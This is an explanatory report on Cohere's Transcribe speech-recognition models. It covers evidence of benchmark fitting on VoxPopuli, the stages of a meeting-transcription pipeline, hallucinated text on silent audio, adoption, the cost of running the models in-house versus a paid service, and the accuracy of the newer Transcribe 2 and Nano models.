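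Lebryk and colleagues did not test Zoom Scribe v1, which trailed Transcribe by only 0.05 points. If Zoom's model transcribes VoxPopuli faithfully, it deserved first place. But its error rate on that set was 5.37 percent, lower than Transcribe's, and all the open models with rates that low repeated many of the benchmark's mistakes. Zoom may have gained as much from repeating them as Cohere did.

Repeating the benchmark's errors explains much less of Transcribe's lead over Whisper, accounting for less than a quarter of the 3.67-point difference on VoxPopuli.

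Another approach is to leave out the sets on which the study found signs of fitting. These are the averages from the March scores:

| Sets left out | Cohere Transcribe | Zoom Scribe v1 | IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.42 | 5.47 | 5.52 |
| VoxPopuli | 5.36 | 5.49 | 5.47 |
| both LibriSpeech sets | 6.63 | 6.56 | 6.65 |
| all three | 6.78 | 6.80 | 6.81 |

Without all three, Transcribe still ranks first among the nine models in Cohere's table, but its lead of 0.02 points is far too small to be meaningful. Leaving out only the audiobooks puts Zoom ahead.

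Lebryk and colleagues did not run the main test on the remaining five sets, so these cannot be assumed to be clean. Several have transcription patterns that a model could learn, such as the verbatim repetitions in AMI's references. Transcribe owes its first place largely to AMI, so a test on AMI would be more informative about the ranking than the VoxPopuli test was.

### The "Benchmark fitting" tab

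Hugging Face has added a tab called "Benchmark fitting" to the Open ASR Leaderboard. It applies two of the tests to all the models, showing how often each one repeats VoxPopuli's errors and how often it switches spellings across all the public datasets. Both tests need only a model's ordinary transcripts, so the tab can cover commercial services whose weights are not public. The tab omits the test with silenced numbers, which would require running every model again on altered recordings.

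The spelling measure also covers the five sets that the study left out, including AMI. It is the weaker of the two measures because a model can match a collection's spelling for legitimate reasons. A buyer comparing two models with nearly equal averages can at least check whether one repeats far more of VoxPopuli's mistakes.

Developers can see the tab too. A company could correct or discard faulty transcripts before training, which would make its model more faithful and probably raise its VoxPopuli error rate. It could also train the model to avoid only the errors the test counts, leaving other benchmark habits in place. Lebryk and colleagues recommend that creators of new tests separate training and test recordings by date or by speaker, and that developers report their main results on data nobody outside the testing organisation can obtain. They add that a model with an error rate below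 3 percent on VoxPopuli's original transcripts must be repeating some of the mistakes.

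## Use in meeting transcription and speech analytics

A company that records its meetings needs a transcript that shows who agreed to do what, gets clients' names right, and lets a reader who doubts a sentence find it in the recording. Call analysis needs the same information for thousands of recordings. A program that looks for complaints must distinguish a customer who says "refund" from an agent who does, and one that measures interruptions needs exact times more than words. Many meeting and call recordings are also confidential.

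The March model returns text alone, so users need other software for timestamps and for speaker diarisation (working out who said what).

| What the record needs | What the March model supplies | What the user has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Words | yes, but also words for some silences | a program that removes silence and noise |
| Speakers | no | diarisation |
| Times | no | alignment of the words to the audio |
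| Names | a spelling that fits the sound and the sentence | correction against a list of names |
| Confidentiality | can run on the user's own hardware | local software for every other step |

### A one-hour meeting, step by step

Suppose four people meet for an hour around one microphone and speak about 9,000 words. A typical pipeline has five steps, and Transcribe performs only the third:

1. Voice activity detection (VAD) finds the stretches that contain speech.
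2. Diarisation divides the speech into turns and gives each turn a speaker label.
3. Transcribe turns the speech into text.
4. Forced alignment finds the start and end of every word, and the software uses these times to match words to speakers.
5. A language model writes a summary, or a search program indexes the text.

A VAD program estimates the probability that each short window of audio contains speech and discards the windows below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the program discards quiet speech, and no later step can recover it. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation software, compared two VAD programs, Silero and TEN, on whispered speech. With default settings, Silero classed 37 percent of the windows as speech and TEN classed 79 percent. TEN was no worse than Silero at rejecting steady noise, but it let through more background talk. In a meeting, Silero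 might therefore miss a murmured aside, and TEN might let through a conversation from the corridor.

Diarisation programs usually describe each stretch of speech by a list of numbers that depends on the voice, then group similar lists. The result is "speaker 1" to "speaker 4", and someone still has to match these labels to names. The standard score is the diarisation error rate:

DER = (missed speech + false speech + speech given to the wrong speaker) / total speech time

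In a meeting with 50 minutes of speech, a diarisation error rate of 10 percent means five minutes of speech that was missed, falsely detected or assigned to the wrong speaker. Interruptions are especially difficult because overlapping voices don't fit either speaker's group well. Word error rate ignores speakers, so a transcript with a word error rate of zero can still attribute a promise to the wrong person. Call centres that transcribe the agent's and the customer's channels separately don't need diarisation.

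In the third step, Cohere Transcribe would make about 730 errors in this meeting if its error rate were the same as on the AMI recordings, and more with a distant microphone.

The aligner takes the finished transcript as correct and looks for the most probable way to lay it over the audio. It chooses the alignment that maximises

Σ_t log p(a_t | x_t)

where x_t is the sound in frame t and a_t is the letter or speech sound that the alignment places there. The letters have to stay in the order of the transcript, and every word needs a place, even one that nobody spoke. An invented sentence therefore gets times too, and it can displace the real words around it.

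Short answers are the easiest to attribute to the wrong speaker. For example, someone asks, "Can you finish the audit by Friday?" and a colleague says "Yes", which takes a quarter of a second. If the diarisation program places the change of speaker 0.3 seconds late, the "Yes" is attributed to the questioner, and the record no longer shows that the colleague agreed.

Some pipelines instead cut the audio at each change of speaker and transcribe each turn separately. Each turn's text is then already matched to a speaker, and the user needs an aligner only for exact word times. But the model receives short clips with little context, and a misplaced cut can split a word. A third option, offered in the ready-made programs from uv-scripts, replaces Transcribe with a different model that produces speaker labels and timestamps together with the text.

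Errors accumulate along the pipeline. As an illustration, suppose the VAD program keeps 99 percent of the words, Transcribe gets 92 percent of those right, and 95 percent of the correct words end up with the right speaker:

0.99 × 0.92 × 0.95 ≈ 0.87

About 1,200 of the 9,000 words would then be missing, wrong or attributed to the wrong speaker, which is more than the WER alone would indicate. A language model summarizing this transcript can correct some mistakes from context, but it can also state a misheard figure as fact in the minutes.

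Search depends more heavily on exact spelling, since a search for "Okafor" won't find "Oakford". Random errors matter less in statistics over many calls, because a complaint that the model garbles in one call will turn up correctly in others. But consistent errors distort the results. If the model misspells a product name the same way every time, the analysis will find no mentions of it.

### Words for silence and noise

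The VAD step also helps keep the March model from transcribing non-speech sounds as words. Cohere's model card recommends either a VAD program or a noise gate, which mutes everything below a set loudness. A noise gate mutes the hum of a quiet room, but a slammed door or a keyboard next to the microphone is loud enough to pass through. A VAD program can also reject loud sounds that don't resemble speech.

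*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains the same fault in OpenAI's Whisper, which has a similar decoder. When the audio contains no information about words, the decoder relies mainly on the patterns of text it learned in training, so it tends to produce a fluent sentence. It should output the end marker immediately, but its training data contains few examples of this because developers usually cut recordings down to the parts with speech.

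Two features of Transcribe may make the problem worse. The software rescales each frequency band within a clip, so faint variations in a silent clip's room noise become as large as the variations in speech. Cohere also trained the model on noisy speech, which teaches it to find words under noise. The company doesn't mention training it on noise alone with an empty transcript.

Independent measurements of invented text cover Whisper more thoroughly than Transcribe. Zolkepli tested Whisper Large v3 on 1,810 clips without speech. The model wrote words for 62 percent of the clips of room tone, 97 percent of the music clips and 90 percent of the clips of other sounds. All three figures rise to 100 percent if a lone full stop counts as invented text, so studies are comparable only if they count the same things. *Beyond Word Error Rate* tested an OpenAI transcription service on ten clips without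 speech, and the service wrote text for all of them, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching."

The fault is more common in meetings than in cleaner recordings. Zolkepli searched several public collections for clips on which the model repeated a token at least six times or wrote words where Silero found no speech. These made up 2.94 percent of clips from AMI's distant-microphone recordings, 0.39 percent from the earnings calls in Earnings22 and 0.05 percent from the parliamentary speeches in VoxPopuli. A leaderboard that consists mainly of clips trimmed to speech will therefore show little of the fault.

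Cohere reports that its March model invented text in almost half of the cases in a test with silence. If someone left the recorder running during a five-minute coffee break, the built-in splitter would produce nine or ten pieces without speech, and at that rate the model would invent text for four or five of them.

Invented text can do harm. In research that Zolkepli cites, Whisper added whole phrases or sentences to about 1 percent of more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection made to study a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Of these additions, 38 percent had harmful content, such as descriptions of violence. Whisper added text more often for speakers with longer pauses, so a hospital that transcribes consultations should not assume that such errors affect all its patients equally.

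### Downloads, apps and partnerships

As of 23 August 2026, Hugging Face counted 530,539 downloads of Cohere Transcribe in the previous month. Zolkepli gives monthly figures of about 4.6 million for Whisper Large v3, 568,000 for NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 and 55,000 for NVIDIA's Canary 1B v2. Within five months, Transcribe had come close to Parakeet, the most popular of Whisper's open rivals. Downloads overstate the number of users, though, because an automated server may fetch the same file many times.

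Outside developers had also built the model into other software by August. Cohere's model card lists mlx-audio (a library for Apple's own processors), a Chrome extension, and the apps Whisper Memos for iPhones, Whisperian for Android and hyprwhspr for Linux. As of late July, Cohere offered the model to large organisations through its entry in the Dell catalogue, for use on Dell's XE9680 servers with NVIDIA H100 or H200 processors.

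The most prominent partnership is with Superwhisper, a Toronto company whose app lets people dictate emails, messages and instructions to AI agents. BetaKit's *Superwhisper partners with Cohere for all-Canadian voice-to-text AI* (2026) reported on 29 July that the app had added Transcribe as an option on laptops and phones. Superwhisper plans to replace NVIDIA's Parakeet with Transcribe as its standard local model. Nico DiPlacido of Superwhisper told BetaKit that the model had a low error rate and could run on consumer hardware.

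Dictation is much easier to transcribe than a meeting. One person speaks close to the microphone and can correct mistakes at once, and nobody needs speaker labels. Superwhisper's choice is therefore weak evidence that the model works well in a conference room. The company also plans to expand its meeting mode, which would compete with the note-taking apps Granola and Fellow while keeping the processing on the user's device. It would need other software for diarisation.

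Cohere has since added Transcribe to its own products. It said on 7 December that Transcribe 2 was available to users of North, its workplace platform, and Compass, its search product. Superwhisper says it will also connect to Cohere's workplace systems, so that a dictated email can draw on the user's work data.

### Running it in-house or paying for a service

A leaked recording of a merger negotiation, a medical consultation or a disciplinary hearing can cause serious damage. A company that uses a cloud service has to trust the provider's security and agree with the provider on where the audio will be stored and for how long. With open weights, a company can instead transcribe the recording on a machine with no internet connection.

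Local processing protects meeting data only during the steps that run locally. If the app sends the transcript to a cloud language model for a summary, the contents of the meeting still reach an outside server. GeekRadar advises checking both where an app sends audio and whether it synchronises text. Local processing doesn't remove legal duties either. A German employer, for example, still needs a legal basis for recording and the participants' consent, and may have to involve the works council.

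Paid services have become cheap. Muse Voice Transcribe, which Meta released on 2 September 2026, costs 18 US cents per hour of audio, according to 智东西's *Meta甩出语音转写“神器”* (2026). It can separate more than 20 speakers in recordings longer than an hour, and users can supply keywords to improve recognition. Google released Gemini 3.5 Transcribe a week earlier. It identifies speakers and timestamps each word in recorded files, and accepts a custom vocabulary, according to 杨's *谷歌推出迄今“最精准”语音转文本模型，从“逐字记录”迈向“理解式转写”*.

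Meta's price makes it possible to calculate how much a company could pay for its own computing before the service became cheaper:

break-even price per hour of computing = RTFx × price per hour of audio

At the RTFx of 28 that uv-scripts measured on an NVIDIA L4, the break-even price for the processor is 28 × $0.18, or about $5 an hour. On an A100, at the leaderboard's speed for long recordings, it is about $75 an hour. A company that pays less than the break-even price and keeps its processor busy will save money on the transcription step.

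Running Transcribe in-house saves little money unless a company has a lot of audio. A thousand hours of meetings a month would cost $180 at Meta's price, which pays for only a few hours of an engineer's time. Meta's price also includes speaker labels, while an in-house team has to install and maintain a separate program for them. But Meta would charge $18,000 for an archive of 100,000 hours, which one A100 could transcribe in under two weeks. At modest volumes, confidentiality is a much better reason than price to run Transcribe in-house.

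Cohere's Model Vault, a hosted copy rented by the hour, falls between the two. A copy that runs all month would have to cost less than 25 cents an hour to match Meta's $180 for a thousand hours of audio. Cohere does not list a price for its transcription API.

### What Transcribe 2 and Nano add

The December models shorten the meeting pipeline because their word timestamps replace the separate aligner and users no longer have to name the language. The timestamps also let a reader search a long recording for "budget" and jump to the moment someone said it.

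The new models are also more accurate. In an hour of speech with 9,000 words, Transcribe 2 would make about 395 errors, Nano 470 and the March model 563, based on their average error rates on the seven public English sets. Cohere says that Transcribe 2 leads the Far-Field ASR Leaderboard and that the new models beat Transcribe Arabic.

Nano comes closer to the larger model in English than in other languages. All the scores below are Cohere's:

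| Test | Transcribe 2 | Nano | Extra errors with Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven public English sets | 4.39% | 5.22% | 19% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties, distant microphones) | 13.26% | 14.92% | 13% |
| Six European languages, leaderboard average | 2.55% | 3.77% | 48% |
| German alone, leaderboard | 2.07% | 3.42% | 65% |
| FLEURS (read sentences), all 14 languages | 2.99% | 4.51% | 51% |

A company that chooses Nano loses fairly little accuracy in English, even on recordings made across a room, but much more in German. Nano still makes fewer errors there than Whisper Large v3.

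On HushBench, which uses audio without speech, Local Model Watch lists rates of invented text of 0.00 percent for Transcribe 2 and 0.61 percent for Nano, both taken from Cohere's model card. If independent tests confirm this, silence will no longer be a good reason to add a VAD program. But a model can also score well on such a test by leaving out real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper trained on non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 17 percent of the room-tone clips, but it recovered just 41 percent of short spoken phrases, compared with 70 percent for the standard model.

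This trade-off is avoidable. Zolkepli retrained Whisper on clips without speech and on clips of a synthetic voice speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to hallucinate. The best version produced text for 2.4 percent of the room-tone clips and recovered 83 percent of the spoken phrases. Transcribe 2 probably drops little ordinary speech, given its low WER, but a test with brief, quiet answers would show whether it transcribes a murmured "yes".

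Users can now choose between verbatim and clean text. Clean mode suits dictated emails and meeting notes, while verbatim mode, the default, is a better starting point for quotations, interviews and legal records. The leaderboard is a poor guide to how well verbatim mode works, because a model that writes every "um" and one that writes none can get the same WER after normalisation. Users who need a full record can check how many fillers the model keeps by comparing a sample of recordings with their transcripts.

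Diarisation is the largest remaining gap. Exact word times help match words to speakers, but they can't correct a diarisation program that misplaces a change of speaker, so the transcript could still attribute the colleague's "yes" to the questioner. According to the model card, Cohere has checked the timestamps only in English, French and Dutch. Users of the other 11 languages should test the timestamps before relying on them for subtitles.

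Users also can't give the models a list of names or technical terms, as they can with Google's service. One workaround is to have a language model compare the transcript with the list of participants and change "Oakford" to "Okafor", but it might also change the name of someone really called Oakford. The licence allows companies to retrain the model on their own vocabulary, but this takes more work and requires recordings with correct transcripts.

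Faisal reports that the vLLM server software can send text for live captions during a recording, but only in segments that a voice activity detection (VAD) program cuts at pauses. The text of a segment therefore doesn't appear until the speaker pauses. Cohere's hosted API still limits each file to 25 megabytes.

Early users' experiences varied with their recordings. In a Hacker News discussion of the release, summarised by Local Model Watch, people who dictated to the new models on MacBooks were mostly pleased, and one found that Nano recognised "C plus plus" and spelt "Gödel" correctly. Another user, who transcribes police and fire radio, compared Transcribe 2 with Whisper Large v3 on hand-labelled recordings and found that Transcribe 2 had a WER of about 10 percent, roughly twice Whisper's. These are single users' reports without published data, but the radio result shows that Transcribe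 2's large lead over Whisper on public tests may not hold for unusual audio.
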